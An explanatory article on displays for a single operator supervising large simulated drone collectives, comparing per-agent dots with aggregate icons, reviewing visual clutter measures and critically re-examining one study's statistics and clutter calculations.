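# Visual clutter and the limits of showing every agent when one operator supervises a large autonomous collective

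## What does an operator of a large collective see on screen?

The operator of a large group of robots usually supervises them from a map on a computer screen. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues studied one such map in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (2020). It covered about two square kilometres of a simulated city. Boxes numbered I to IV marked four home sites, and 200 simulated drones flew out from each to look for a better site for their group to move to. Sixteen numbered squares appeared as the drones discovered candidate sites, with brighter green indicating a better site. About once a minute, the single operator also had to answer a question such as "What collectives are investigating Target 3?"

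Some participants looked for the answer on a map with 800 coloured dots, one for each drone. Others had the same kind of boxes and squares but no dots, and relied on icon shading and pop-up windows. Whether the dots help depends partly on visual clutter, an excess or disorder of displayed items that makes a task harder. It also depends on the operator's job, which doesn't include flying the drones when there are 800 of them.

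### Steering a group without commanding its members

Each of the four groups is a *collective*, a large group of simple autonomous *agents* (here, drones) whose joint behaviour arises from local interactions. Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, put the threshold for a collective at 50 robots and distinguish two animal models. Fish in a school move together by reacting to their neighbours, and a collective that does the same is a *swarm*, though many authors use "swarm" for any collective. Ants and honeybees pool what they know at a nest. The robotic counterpart of the nest is the *hub*, the home site where agents meet, exchange information and receive the operator's commands.

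The drones choose a site much as honeybees do, without any drone holding a plan for the group. A drone leaves the hub, finds a site, makes a noisy estimate of its value and flies back. The better the site, the more readily it recruits other drones at the hub. Recruits fly out to make their own estimates, and contact with supporters of a rival site can cancel their support. A drone that receives fifteen messages in a row in favour of the same site commits to it, and soon the whole hub moves there.

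A swarm differs from a small group of robots that an operator commands individually. Walker explains in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (2017) that a conventional multi-robot team has explicit goals and plans, and its members can take separate roles. A swarm operator typically cannot address one robot directly, and that robot probably could not do much for the mission alone.

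*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) compares the operator's effort with the running time of an algorithm. If each of n robots needs individual attention, effort grows in proportion to n, written O(n). If the operator draws a region on the map and the robots coordinate the search among themselves, effort stays constant, O(1), whether ten robots respond or a thousand. If the operator has to coordinate robots that depend on one another, as when several push one box, effort grows faster than the number of robots.

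One operator can therefore command only a fairly small number of robots individually. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, put the practical limit at tens of robots per operator, even with good path planning and target detection. That estimate is old, but *FleetScape* (2026), a mixed-reality interface with a three-dimensional miniature of the site and direct control of single drones, still met limits on fleet size in an evaluation with six professional pilots. Effort that stays constant as the collective grows, or O(1), is also something of an ideal. When an operator must split a collective and give the parts different orders, the effort falls somewhere between O(1) and O(n), which is effort proportional to the number of robots.

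In the site-selection task, the operator has three commands. *Investigate* makes ten undecided drones, 5% of the collective, support a chosen site. *Abandon* withdraws support from a site. *Decide* ends the deliberation, and the software accepts it only once 30% of the collective favours the site. The operator sends all three commands to the hub, because Cody and colleagues did not want to assume a radio link to every drone in the field. So the operator influences a process that would usually reach some decision without help. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall point out in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* that human input can inhibit useful swarm behaviour as well as guide it.

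### What supervision demands, and how researchers test it

*Supervision* is a loop of noticing, understanding, predicting and intervening. Suppose support for a nearby site is rising. The operator notices this and understands that a better site lies farther out. Distant sites take longer to find and evaluate, so a collective tends to undervalue them. The operator predicts that the drones will choose the nearby site, and either issues an *abandon* command or waits. Waiting can help because a swarm may need time to settle after one command before the next is useful, an effect Walker calls "neglect benevolence".

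The steps before the intervention make up *situation awareness*. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) summarises the standard account, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out in 1995. It has three levels, each building on the one before: perception of what is there, comprehension of what it means together, and projection of what will happen next.

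To test situation awareness, experimenters ask the operator *probe questions* during the task. A question about Target 3 tests perception, "Which Collective has achieved a majority support for Target 7?" tests comprehension, and "Will support for Target 1 decrease?" tests projection. Roundtree and colleagues scored each participant by the percentage of twelve such questions answered correctly.

The method is more objective than asking people how aware they felt, but it does not fully separate the levels of awareness. An operator with the right pop-up window open can read off the support for Target 7 without comprehending much, so a screen that displays the answer can raise the comprehension score. The questions are also a second task and may draw attention away from the main one.

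*Workload* is the demand that a task places on the operator. Researchers most often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration after the task. These ratings are weighted and combined into an overall score. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that people can only give such ratings in retrospect, which is one reason why some laboratories record brain activity, heart rate or pupil size instead. In their own experiments, participants tended to rate their workload higher after a small cut in the number of drones than when the number had been the same all along, so a rating can also reflect what was on the screen just before.

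### From every agent to one icon

An *individual display* shows every agent at its own position. Roundtree and colleagues coloured each dot by state: yellow for drones still exploring, green for those that favoured a site, and blue for those that had committed or were moving. Other designers add a short line to show heading. The operator can see a stray, a gap, or a stream of drones all going one way, but the dots do not give a total for each state. The difference between 25% and 35% of a collective favouring a site determines whether a *decide* command will work. This difference is hard to judge by eye, so the software showed the counts in pop-up windows.

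The mildest reduction is to show a few agents and hide the rest. Walker tried two ways of choosing which robots to show, both of which the robots can carry out among themselves. The first shows up to eight robots that define the smallest ellipse around the swarm, so the operator sees its outline but learns nothing about the inside. The second spreads the visible robots through the swarm. A robot that has had no visible neighbour for about ten seconds becomes visible itself for about ten seconds. This gives the operator a small sample of the whole swarm, but the sample keeps changing, so the operator cannot follow any one robot for long.

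In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), the operator wears a headset and sees through the camera of only one drone in the swarm. This view suits steering past obstacles better than keeping track of a whole city.

An *aggregate display* replaces the agents with a summary. In Walker's version, a green cross marks the swarm's centroid, a red ellipse encloses the whole swarm, and a yellow ellipse encloses the middle half of it. If the yellow ellipse sits to one side of the red one, the swarm is denser on that side. The operator can see the swarm's location, its extent and a rough indication of its density, but not the positions or headings of individual agents.

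The ellipse also hides the swarm's shape, since a swarm that has split in two can still appear as one ellipse with empty ground in the middle. Walker's cross marks the midpoint between the extreme coordinates, not the average position, so one straggler can pull it far from most of the swarm.

A *heat map* colours each patch of ground by how many agents are over it, so it can show a split, a hole or a curved front that an ellipse would hide. It cannot distinguish individual agents, and a drone with a dead sensor adds as much colour as a working one. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming* (2021), Soorati, Clark and colleagues showed 100 people a simulation of 50 drones as a heat map and as individual dots. Most preferred the heat map for large swarms and the dots for spotting errors. The same team then built an interface with two heat maps that, instead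 of density, show the drones' estimate of what they have found in each patch and the level of confidence in that estimate.

The last kind of display shows one icon per collective. In the interface of Cody and colleagues, each hub is a box with four quarters, for agents that are uncommitted, favour a site, have committed, or are moving. A quarter is more opaque when more agents are in that state. Each candidate site is a square. Its green half shows the site's value, and its blue half shows the site's support from the collective that backs it most. The square gains a blue outline when that support passes 30%.

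The display no longer shows any agent's position, so the operator can't see where the drones are searching or whether some have stopped. The operator can see the state of the vote at a glance, which may be most of what matters for choosing a site but would be nearly useless for steering a swarm around an obstacle.

### Why the usual display shows everyone

Roundtree and colleagues call the individual display the "traditional" one. It seems to have become traditional more by default than because anyone argued for it. According to Walker, much of the relevant work set out to study control, "with the visualization added as an afterthought". A simulator already holds the coordinates of every robot, so drawing a dot for each is probably easiest. As of 2017, real swarms rarely left the laboratory and often had fewer than 100 members, so the dots were unlikely to crowd the screen.

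There are also better reasons to show every agent. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need to reach individual agents, for instance to diagnose a fault. Some control methods also depend on the agents' positions. In the 2013 experiment by Kolling and colleagues, operators steered swarms of 50 to 200 robots either by selecting some of them with a box and choosing a behaviour, or by placing a virtual beacon that changed the behaviour of any robot nearby. Only selection requires the robots' locations, but it generally gave better results, so a designer who stops showing individual robots may be giving up the stronger form of control.

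The operator's limited attention and the radio bandwidth restrict how much a display can show. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information on a screen, because there is more to read and process. For bandwidth, Walker gives the example of 200 robots that each report two coordinates, a heading and a speed at 16 bits apiece, so a single update of the whole swarm takes 12,800 bits. At sixty updates a second, the rate of Walker's simulator, that is 768,000 bits a second. Walker thinks a single update would be well within reach for a swarm on the Moon but far too much for one in the deep ocean. Giving every robot its own link would also crowd the frequencies and cause messages to arrive out of order.

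The displays need very different amounts of data from the link. The counts below come from Walker's descriptions where available (two coordinates and a heading per robot for the full display) and from simple arithmetic elsewhere.

| Display | Numbers per update, 200 agents | Numbers per update, 2,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent | 600 | 6,000 |
| Agents on the edge only | at most 16 | at most 16 |
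| Agents spread through the swarm | 2 to 200 | 2 to 2,000 |
| Centroid and two ellipses | 34 | 34 |
| Heat map, 40 by 40 cells | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| One icon per collective | 4, plus value and support for each site | 4, plus value and support for each site |

The heat map takes the same amount of data however many agents there are, but on this count it needs more than the dots do until the group passes about 530. For smaller groups, the reason to use it has to be that it demands less of the operator's attention. The other summaries require the agents to communicate first, because they have to work out the ellipse or the tally among themselves over short-range radio. This is often worthwhile, because neighbours are close together and the operator may be far away.

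Delay also makes the individual display less accurate. At the 60 kilometres an hour that Cody and colleagues assume, a drone covers about 167 metres in ten seconds, a third of the radius that each collective searches. With a ten-second lag, a dot that looks exact can be off by up to that distance, while the centre of a collective that hovers around its hub has hardly moved.

Bandwidth and attention limits call for different remedies. If every position reaches the operator's computer, the software can draw any of these displays and let the operator switch between them, but if only a summary arrives, it can't recover the individual positions. An early experiment described in the survey by Kolling and colleagues varied whether the link sent one robot's position, the centroid and average heading, or everything. Operators did about as well with the centroid and average heading as with everything.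 Roundtree and colleagues simulated their drones, so every position was available without a bandwidth limit, and their comparison bears only on attention.

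## What is visual clutter, and how is it measured?

Roundtree and colleagues measured clutter as the share of the screen that objects cover. By that definition, the pop-up window that shows an operator the support for Target 7 adds as much clutter as 514 drones. Many researchers would disagree, because they call an item clutter only if it gets in the way of the task. The word has at least three meanings, so a display can be cluttered by one definition but not by another.

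### Quantity, disorder and harm

The simplest meaning of visual clutter is quantity, either the number of items or the area they fill. Researchers who study visual search call the number of items a person has to look through the *set size*. Henderson, Chanceaux and Smith (2009), in *The influence of clutter on real-world scene search*, note that set size accounts for much of the variation in search time when the display is a controlled array of separate items. Photographs have no obvious item count, since a full bookshelf could be one item or two hundred. A map of 800 dots is closer to the controlled array, at least until the dots start to merge.

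Disorder affects search separately from the number of items, so the same number can take more or less time to search depending on how they are arranged. Moacdieh and Sarter (2017), in *The Effects of Data Density, Display Organization, and Stress on Search Performance*, varied the number of icons and their grouping independently. More icons and poor grouping each lengthened the search and led to more errors, and poor grouping made the effect of extra icons worse. In *Stage-Specific Effects of Spatial Organization on Visual Search Under Clutter*, an experiment from September 2026, extra clutter slowed people most when the layout was random, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Drones that are out exploring probably resemble the random layout.

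In *Natural image clutter degrades overt search performance independently of set size*, Semizer and Michel held set size constant while people looked for common objects in natural images. People still did worse on the more cluttered images.

The third meaning is harm to performance. The vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz and colleagues, quoted in *Predicting human complexity perception of real-world scenes*, define clutter as "the state in which excess items, or their representation or organization" make people worse at some task. Nadine Moacdieh and Nadine Sarter combined all three meanings in their 2015 review of display clutter. *How do we react to cluttered displays?* (Kanaan and Moacdieh, 2021) summarises their definition as the presence of high data density, poor organisation and an abundance of irrelevant information that leads to worse performance.

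That definition is the fullest but also the most awkward to use. If a display counts as cluttered only when people perform badly with it, then "clutter harms performance" is true by definition and can't be tested. Anyone who wants to know whether 800 dots hurt an operator's performance needs to measure clutter separately from performance and then compare the two.

Relevance is also hard to measure, because it depends on the task as much as on the display. An operator looking for one faulty drone needs the dots, while an operator choosing a site may need none of them. Kanaan and Moacdieh make a similar point about users, that a display that slows one may not slow another with different goals or experience.

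According to *An integrated measure of display clutter* (Pankok and Kaber, 2018), the 2015 review sorted methods of measuring clutter into four groups: image processing, performance tests, subjective ratings and eye tracking. The groups don't measure quite the same thing. In *Visual clutter*, Semizer, Gopu and Weiss (2026) used semi-realistic images that differed in the number of items, their arrangement and the complexity of the surface under them. All three factors contributed to clutter, but the image metrics and the human ratings each captured only some of them.

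### How the image-based measures work

An image-based measure scores the clutter in a screenshot as a single number. Rosenholtz, Li and Nakano (2007) provide software for two such measures in *Feature Congestion and Subband Entropy measures of visual clutter*, and they tested both against a third, edge density, in the accompanying journal article.

*Edge density* is the share of pixels that lie on an edge, where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Computing it takes only two lines of code. Colour does not affect the score, so a green dot on a grey background of equal brightness would add nothing to it.

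*Feature congestion* is based on the idea that the more cluttered a display is, the harder it is to add a new item that would reliably draw attention. In a part of the map where all the drones are yellow, a red dot would stand out at once, but where they are already yellow, green, blue and red, no new colour would stand out much. The measure quantifies this by calculating how much the features near each point already vary.

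The software first makes separate maps of the image's colour, brightness contrast and orientation (the tilt of lines and edges), each at several scales from fine to coarse. Around every point it then computes each feature's local variance and covariance, which measure how widely the values spread and whether they vary together. It keeps the largest value across the scales and takes a weighted sum of the three features. This produces a map of congestion, and the whole image's score is the map's average.

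*Subband entropy* treats clutter as information. A plain image compresses well, because much of it can be predicted from the rest, and a cluttered one compresses badly. The software splits the image into bands, each holding detail of one size and orientation, much as a JPEG encoder separates coarse from fine detail. Within a band it sorts the values into bins and computes the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

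Here pᵢ is the share of values that fall in bin i. If every value falls in one bin, H is 0 bits. If the values are spread evenly over four bins, H is 2 bits. The score is a weighted sum of the entropies across the bands. Entropy depends on how often each value occurs, not where, so a neat grid of dots and a loose scatter of the same dots can have similar entropy in the finest bands, even though people do not find them equally easy to search.

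None of the three scores has a natural unit or an agreed limit. Kanaan and Moacdieh computed them for 40 screenshots of shopping websites, some of which they picked for being especially bad. Feature congestion ran from 2.51 to 12.27 (average 5.03), subband entropy from 1.94 to 4.99 (average 3.47), and edge density from 0.024 to 0.13 (average 0.067). They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1, averaged the three, and called the 20 highest-scoring websites high in clutter. This ranks the websites only against each other. A designer could compare two versions of an operator's map the same way, but the method doesn't give a score above which a map is too cluttered.

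### How well do the scores predict search time?

Clutter measures predict search performance well on maps, moderately on photographs in one study, and hardly at all on natural scenes in another. In the map experiments by Rosenholtz and colleagues, people searched geographic maps for small arrows or small striped patches that the experimenters had added. Henderson and colleagues gave 16 students about six seconds to find a tiny grey T or L in each of 60 photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes. *Regional effects of clutter on human target detection performance* (Asher and colleagues, 2013) also used natural scenes.

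The table gives the correlation r between each score and search time. An r of 0 means no linear relation, and an r of 1 means a perfect one. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in search time that the score accounts for.

| Measure | Maps, Rosenholtz and colleagues | Photographs, Henderson and colleagues | Natural scenes, Asher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge density | no figure in the review | 0.53 | 0.02 |
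| Feature congestion | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Subband entropy | 0.75 to 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

Most of these figures come from the review by Pankok and Kaber, with one correction. They list 0.27 as Henderson's correlation for feature congestion, but in the original paper 0.27 is the squared correlation, so the correlation itself is 0.52. Without the correction, feature congestion appears to perform much worse than edge density on photographs, when the two perform about equally well.

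Clutter scores account for more than half of the variation in search time on maps, between 18% and 28% in Henderson's photographs, and almost none in the study by Asher and colleagues. Henderson and colleagues suspect that much of the unexplained variation comes from factors the scores leave out, such as crowding (trouble identifying an object when others lie close to it), the meaning of the scene and how familiar it is. An operator's screen is a map with small symbols on it, so the higher figures may be more relevant. But the people who designed the measures produced those figures, and they used still maps.

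In the photographs of Henderson and colleagues, edge density, the simplest measure, correlated with search time, missed targets, the delay before the first eye movement and how long the eyes paused, even though it contains no colour information. Subband entropy also correlated with all four, but feature congestion, the only measure that includes colour, showed no relation to the delay before the first eye movement. However, Rosenholtz and colleagues found in a separate experiment that variation in colour matters, and an operator's map uses colour to show what the drones are doing, so edge density alone would be a risky choice there.

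People's own judgement of clutter may be a better guide than any of this software. In a 2011 study by Neider and Zelinsky, included in Pankok and Kaber's review, people's rankings of images by clutter correlated with search time at 0.72 to 0.73, compared with 0.31 to 0.56 for edge density. In flight simulators, though, the correlations between clutter ratings and flying performance were mostly weak.

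Pankok and Kaber responded by combining image, opinion and eye movements in one formula:

clutter = (longest glance ÷ its maximum) × fixation frequency × (w₁ × edge density ÷ its maximum + w₂ × clutter rating ÷ its maximum)

A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot, and fixation frequency is the share of all fixations that land on the display. The weights w₁ and w₂ can change with the task. In a driving simulator where people had to find information on a navigation screen, this measure correlated more strongly with driving performance than earlier measures did, especially for displays with little clutter. However, it can only be calculated once someone is using the display with an eye tracker running. Long glances are also hard to interpret, because they can mean that a display is useful or that it is hard to read.

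### What a still image leaves out

The three standard scores do not depend on what the viewer is looking for. *Robust Target-Related Clutter Metrics for Natural Images* builds on two measures by Semizer and Michel that compare the features of the background with those of the target. One uses the particular target in the image, and the other uses the target's whole category, so it also works when no target is present. Similarity to the target would matter on the map in Roundtree's experiment, where green marks both a valuable site and a drone that favours one. Green dots should make a bright green square harder to find than yellow dots would, however many pixels each covers.

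Overlap causes problems that feature congestion does not fully measure. In *Quantitative effects of overlay clutter and information access effort* (2024), people used two sets of information that were either overlaid or separate. Feature congestion predicted their performance, but adding a term for the overlay improved the prediction. *Distracted Robot* (2025) notes that feature congestion is computed from a flat image and cannot detect objects hidden behind others. It therefore scores the scene from two viewpoints, which suits a robot arm at a table but would not help with a dot underneath a pop-up window.

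Newer work on data graphics suggests that the right score also depends on the type of display. *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?* (2025) compared 12 image metrics with 349 people's judgements of how complex 1,800 visualisations looked. The number of corners and the number of distinct colours were reliable predictors throughout. Feature congestion was the strongest predictor for images rich in continuous colour or texture, which seem closer to a heat map than to a field of dots. However, the participants did not search the images for anything.

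All of these measures score a still image, so they ignore a swarm's motion. A screenshot of 800 drones in flight gets the same score as a screenshot of 800 parked ones. But motion does affect how hard it is to follow an object. *Dynamic backgrounds enhance the confusion effect*, an October 2026 study in which students tried to follow one square among 20, 40 or 80, found that a moving background made the task harder.

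*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for software that generates animations, may have the closest thing to a clutter score for moving displays. The score divides a video into separate bursts of change, adds up how much the shapes change in each, and divides the total by terms for the amount of text on screen and the complexity of the request. A very low score indicates something close to a slide show, and a very high one indicates too much decorative motion. The score grades animations, and it is unknown whether it would predict how long a person takes to find a drone. Moving displays still seem to lack a measure equivalent to feature congestion for maps.

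### Covered area on the operator's map

Roundtree and colleagues used a much simpler measure, the area that objects cover. They computed it for the whole screen (*global clutter*) and for a circle around the collective or site in the current probe question (*local clutter*).

There is evidence for measuring global and local clutter separately. Lohrenz, Beck and colleagues (2008), in *Measurement and Analysis of Clutter in Electronic Displays*, found that global clutter tracked people's ratings of a map, while local clutter tracked their search performance. In a later map study by Lohrenz and Beck, people started in the less cluttered areas, moved on to more cluttered ones and tended to avoid the most cluttered altogether. In Henderson's study of photographs, by contrast, student participants first looked at an area with more clutter than chance would predict, and how long their eyes paused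 depended on the clutter of the whole scene, not the clutter near the point of gaze. An operator's screen is more like the maps than the photographs, so local clutter is probably the more important one to measure.

The two formulas, with all areas in square pixels, are:

local clutter (%) = 100 × (hubs + targets + agents + information windows) ÷ (π × 254²)

global clutter (%) = 100 × (fixed panels + hubs + targets + agents + information windows) ÷ 2,073,600

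The radius of 254 pixels stands for the 500 metres that a collective searches, and 2,073,600 is the number of pixels on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080. The local formula counts only what lies inside the circle, plus the windows that belong to those hubs and targets. Each kind of item has a fixed area:

| Item | Area in square pixels | Agents with the same total area |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 64 | 1 |
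| Target | 1,720 | 27 |
| Highlighted target | 2,350 | 37 |
| Hub | 2,464 | 39 |
| Collective's information window | 25,740 | 402 |
| Target's information window | 32,922 | 514 |

If a circle contains one hub, its 200 agents and five highlighted targets, the agents cover 200 × 64 = 12,800 square pixels, the hub 2,464 and the targets 5 × 2,350 = 11,750, for a total of 27,014. The circle's area is about 202,700 square pixels, so local clutter is about 13%. The agents account for less than half of the covered area. If the operator opens one target's information window, the covered area rises to 59,936 square pixels and local clutter to about 30%.

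The agents take up an even smaller share of the whole screen. The fixed panels, such as the command buttons and the message log, cover 493,414 square pixels, or 23.8% of the screen, before the first drone takes off. All 800 agents add 2.5%, and two open target windows add 3.2%.

Edge density would rank the same objects very differently. If each dot is a square of 8 by 8 pixels, 28 of its 64 pixels lie on its outline. A square window of 32,922 square pixels has about 720 pixels on its outline, as many as 26 dots. Text inside the window would add edges, but perhaps not enough to match the 514 dots that cover about the same area. Whether one window clutters a map more than 200 drones do depends on the measure, and covered area assigns the drones about as little clutter as any measure could.

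The paper gives the map's scale as 1.97 pixels per metre, but it should be 1.97 metres per pixel (500 metres divided by 254 pixels). At the printed scale, the circle would have a radius of 985 pixels and a larger area than the screen. The printed formula also has 500 instead of 254 in the denominator, which would reduce the 13% above to 3.4%. These mistakes seem to be confined to the write-up. The text describes converting metres to pixels first, and the lowest local values in the results, 8% to 9%, are what 200 agents, a hub and a single target would give in a circle with a radius of 254 pixels.

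A more serious problem is that the formula adds up areas as if objects never overlapped. This hardly matters when the drones are scattered over the circle, since 200 small dots at random positions would lose only about 3% of their total area to overlap. But these drones fly back to the hub to exchange information, and the hub's box has room for only 38 dots side by side. If all 200 gathered there, they would cover little more than the box, but the formula would still give 12,800 square pixels.

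Windows distort the score further. Operators could drag them around, and the software did not record their final positions, so the researchers assumed that every window lay inside the circle and covered nothing else. When a question concerned two collectives or targets, they also added the two percentages. Local clutter could therefore exceed 100%, which is impossible for a share of an area, and in one case it reached 177%.

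The formula has no term for colour, motion or similarity either. It gives the same result for 200 yellow dots as for 200 dots in mixed colours, and for a drone that hovers as for one that crosses the operator's line of sight. It also leaves out relevance, so opening a window to answer a question raises the clutter score, even though that window would hardly count as clutter under the definition in Moacdieh and Sarter's review.

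The biggest weakness of the clutter scores for deciding whether to show every agent is that the dots add a constant amount. Roundtree and colleagues assumed that all 200 drones of a collective are always within its circle, and they counted all 800 on the screen throughout. On the individual display, global clutter therefore changes only when targets appear, change their outline or vanish, or when the operator opens or closes a window. Local clutter changes for much the same reasons. They found no correlation between local clutter and correct answers to the probe questions, but because the dots' contribution to the score barely varies, only a comparison of the two displays can reveal an effect of the dots.

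## Does hiding the individual agents improve supervision?

In the comparison by Roundtree and colleagues, operators who saw no individual drones answered more questions correctly, picked the best site more often and decided slightly faster than operators who saw all 800. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from hiding the drones, because the two displays also had different icons and the two groups took part in separate experiments.

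In the version of the study published in *Swarm Intelligence* in 2021, Roundtree and colleagues again conclude that the aggregate display works better. The figures below come from the 2020 preprint.

### The task and the two groups

Each of the operator's four collectives had to choose the best site within 500 metres of its hub, move the hub there, and then choose again from there. Site values ranged from 67 to 100. Each operator did an easy session, with the best sites near the hubs, and a hard session, with the best sites far away. Each session lasted about ten minutes and ended after eight decisions, or after six if the time had run out.

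The operator could issue *investigate*, *abandon* and *decide* commands. The operator could also do nothing, since a collective moved on its own once half of its drones backed the same site. The operator also had to stop two collectives from choosing the same site, because only the first to arrive could settle there and the other had to turn back. Each session had six probe questions, the first after 50 seconds.

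On the individual display, the operator could watch drones move between a hub and a site they favoured. Each drone was a dot coloured by its state, not its collective, so a green dot near a site within reach of two hubs could belong to either collective. The aggregate display had shaded icons instead of dots. On both displays, a hub's information window showed the exact number of drones in each state, and a site's window showed the support from each collective.

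Twenty-eight people used the aggregate display at Vanderbilt University, and 33 used the individual display at Oregon State University. The researchers dropped five of the 33, four because the software failed and one because of an inconsistency in the procedure, which left 28 in each group. The analysis covers each person's first twelve decisions, or 336 decisions per display.

### Better answers and better choices

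The last two rows of the table show how the collectives did in simulations without an operator, which the researchers ran for each experiment.

| Measure | Individual display | Aggregate display |
|---|---|---|
| Probe questions answered correctly | 65.3% | 89.9% |
| Perception questions | 58.6% | 91.7% |
| Comprehension questions | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| Projection questions | 65.5% | 89.9% |
| Best site chosen, all decisions | 75.0% | 88.4% |
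| Best site chosen, easy decisions | 81.4% | 94.4% |
| Best site chosen, hard decisions | 66.2% | 81.4% |
| Average decision time | 4.32 minutes | 3.97 minutes |
| Best site chosen, no operator | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| Average decision time, no operator | 4.80 minutes | 4.79 minutes |

The gap is widest for perception, at 33 percentage points. Perception questions, such as "What collectives are investigating Target 3?", are about what is happening now. The dots show where every drone is, but an operator who looks only at them has to work out which hub the drones came from to identify the collectives.

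Users of the individual display picked the best site in 252 of 336 decisions (75%), and users of the aggregate display in 297 (88%). In simulations with no operator, the collectives found the best site about 74% of the time. An operator with the individual display made them about half a minute faster but hardly more accurate, while an operator with the aggregate display made them about 50 seconds faster and raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points.

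Roundtree and colleagues also report a highly significant improvement over the simulation for the individual display. That result seems to come from how they scored the data. Each human decision scored 0 or 100, but the simulation scores look like averages over several decisions, with a median of 70. In a test that compares ranks, most human decisions (the 75% that scored 100) beat a typical simulation score, even though the two averages are almost the same.

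The aggregate display's advantage is also smaller when choices are scored by the value of the chosen site, which gives credit for near misses. The average value was 92.1 with the aggregate display and 90.3 with the individual display, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Another weakness is that the tests on choices and decision times treat all 672 decisions as independent, although each person made twelve of them. If two decisions by the same person correlate at only 0.1, the variance of each group's average roughly doubles (1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1). The 13-point gap in correct choices would probably still be statistically significant after accounting for this, but the 21-second gap in decision time might not, since its p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the displays made no difference) was already 0.03. The comparison of probe answers doesn't have this problem,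 because it uses one score per person.

Users of the aggregate display were both faster and more accurate, so they were not trading accuracy for speed. On the individual display, slower decisions were less often correct (r = −0.27 overall and −0.42 for easy decisions). These negative correlations contradict the paper's discussion, which interprets them as showing that longer decisions helped. Perhaps the collectives took longest when the drones were split between several sites, and those decisions were also the most likely to go wrong.

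The researchers also say the aggregate display works equally well for people of different abilities. People who were better at mentally rotating objects answered slightly more questions correctly on the individual display (r = 0.17), but not on the aggregate display. However, the median user of the aggregate display got 11 of 12 questions right, so there was little room for greater ability to raise scores.

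### Did the aggregate display reduce workload?

Overall workload on the NASA Task Load Index was slightly but not significantly lower with the aggregate display. Of the six scales that make up the total, some were lower with that display and others were higher. The table shows each scale's weighted contribution.

| Scale | Individual display | Aggregate display |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 19.3 | 23.6 |
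| Physical demand | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Time demand | 11.8 | 10.9 |
| Performance | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| Effort | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| Frustration | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Total | 62.1 | 57.1 |

Only the differences in mental demand and performance were statistically significant. Users of the individual display had the higher performance score, which almost certainly means they thought they had done worse. Roundtree and colleagues interpreted it as meaning they thought they had done better, but the standard form asks people to rate their performance from good to poor, so a high score is bad. The table is consistent with this, because the six scales add up to the total workload, and it would make no sense for feeling successful to increase workload.

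Read that way, the ratings fit the other results, since people who used the aggregate display did better and also believed they did better. On a separate scale from 1 to 7, they also rated their understanding of the collectives higher (5.8 against 4.9) and their performance in choosing the best site slightly higher.

The corrected reading also changes what the total means, because the whole difference between the displays comes from the performance scale, which measures how well people thought they had done. Without that scale, the totals are 51.5 for the individual display and 52.0 for the aggregate one. So the aggregate display did not really make the job less demanding. Its users found the job more mentally demanding and were probably less frustrated by it.

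The extra mental demand may arise because an operator who can't watch the dots move from one site to another has to infer the change from shading and numbers. It could also come from doing more, since users of the aggregate display made 186 left-clicks on sites per person, compared with 98 on the individual display.

### More covered area, yet better answers

In the reported figures, the aggregate display was slightly more cluttered than the individual one, so any benefit from hiding the drones does not appear to come from reduced clutter. While operators were answering a question, objects covered an average of 31.4% of the aggregate display and 30.1% of the individual one, a small but statistically significant difference in global clutter. Local clutter was 35.6% and 34.3%, respectively. That difference was not significant, and local clutter did not correlate with correct answers on either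 display.

Roundtree and colleagues attribute the gap to the information windows, since two extra site windows cover more area than removing every drone frees. Subtracting the fixed panels, the hubs, sixteen sites and the dots from the average covered area leaves an area equal to about one site window on the individual display and between three and four on the aggregate display.

*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) looked more closely at how the same operators used the windows. Users of the aggregate display opened the windows no more often than users of the individual display (1.7 versus 1.9 times per decision for each site they checked), but they left them open longer. The window of the site that a collective finally chose was open for 31% of the decision time on the aggregate display and 22% on the individual one.

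The windows also contained many of the answers, since 16 of the 24 probe questions in the experiments depended on numbers that a window showed. On the aggregate display, operators answered perception questions slightly better when there was more global clutter in the preceding 15 seconds (r = 0.16). This gives little reason to think that clutter itself helps, because the covered area included information that the operator needed.

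The clutter figures for the aggregate display are also questionable. The fixed panels, the four hubs and the sixteen sites, all with outlines, together cover only 26.1% of the screen, yet the lowest global clutter the researchers report for that display is 27.9%. That figure can be right only if every operator had at least two windows open whenever a question came up.

The local figures are even harder to explain. The lowest value for the aggregate display is 9%, which is too low to include an open window, since the smallest window alone covers 12.7% of the circle. But it is too high for a hub and four outlined sites, which cover 5.9%, or a hub and one site, which cover 2.4%. The lowest value for the individual display is almost the same, at 8% to 9%. Adding the 200 dots of one collective, which cover 6.3%, to a hub and one site would bring the total to 8.7%.

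So the calculation may have included the drones on both displays, although according to the paper it left them out for the aggregate one. If so, global clutter on the aggregate display was really about 28.9%, less than the 30.1% on the individual display, and there is no puzzle to explain. The average would then leave room for about two open windows instead of three or four, which also fits better with how long the operators kept them open. The published averages and ranges are not enough to settle this.

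The difference in clutter, measured by covered area, was about one percentage point in either direction, which seems far too small to explain a 25-point improvement in accuracy. The dots might still have hurt accuracy in ways that area doesn't measure, for instance by moving or by being the same green as the valuable sites. Distance may also have mattered, because users of the individual display answered perception questions slightly less well when they had been clicking farther from the object they were asked about.

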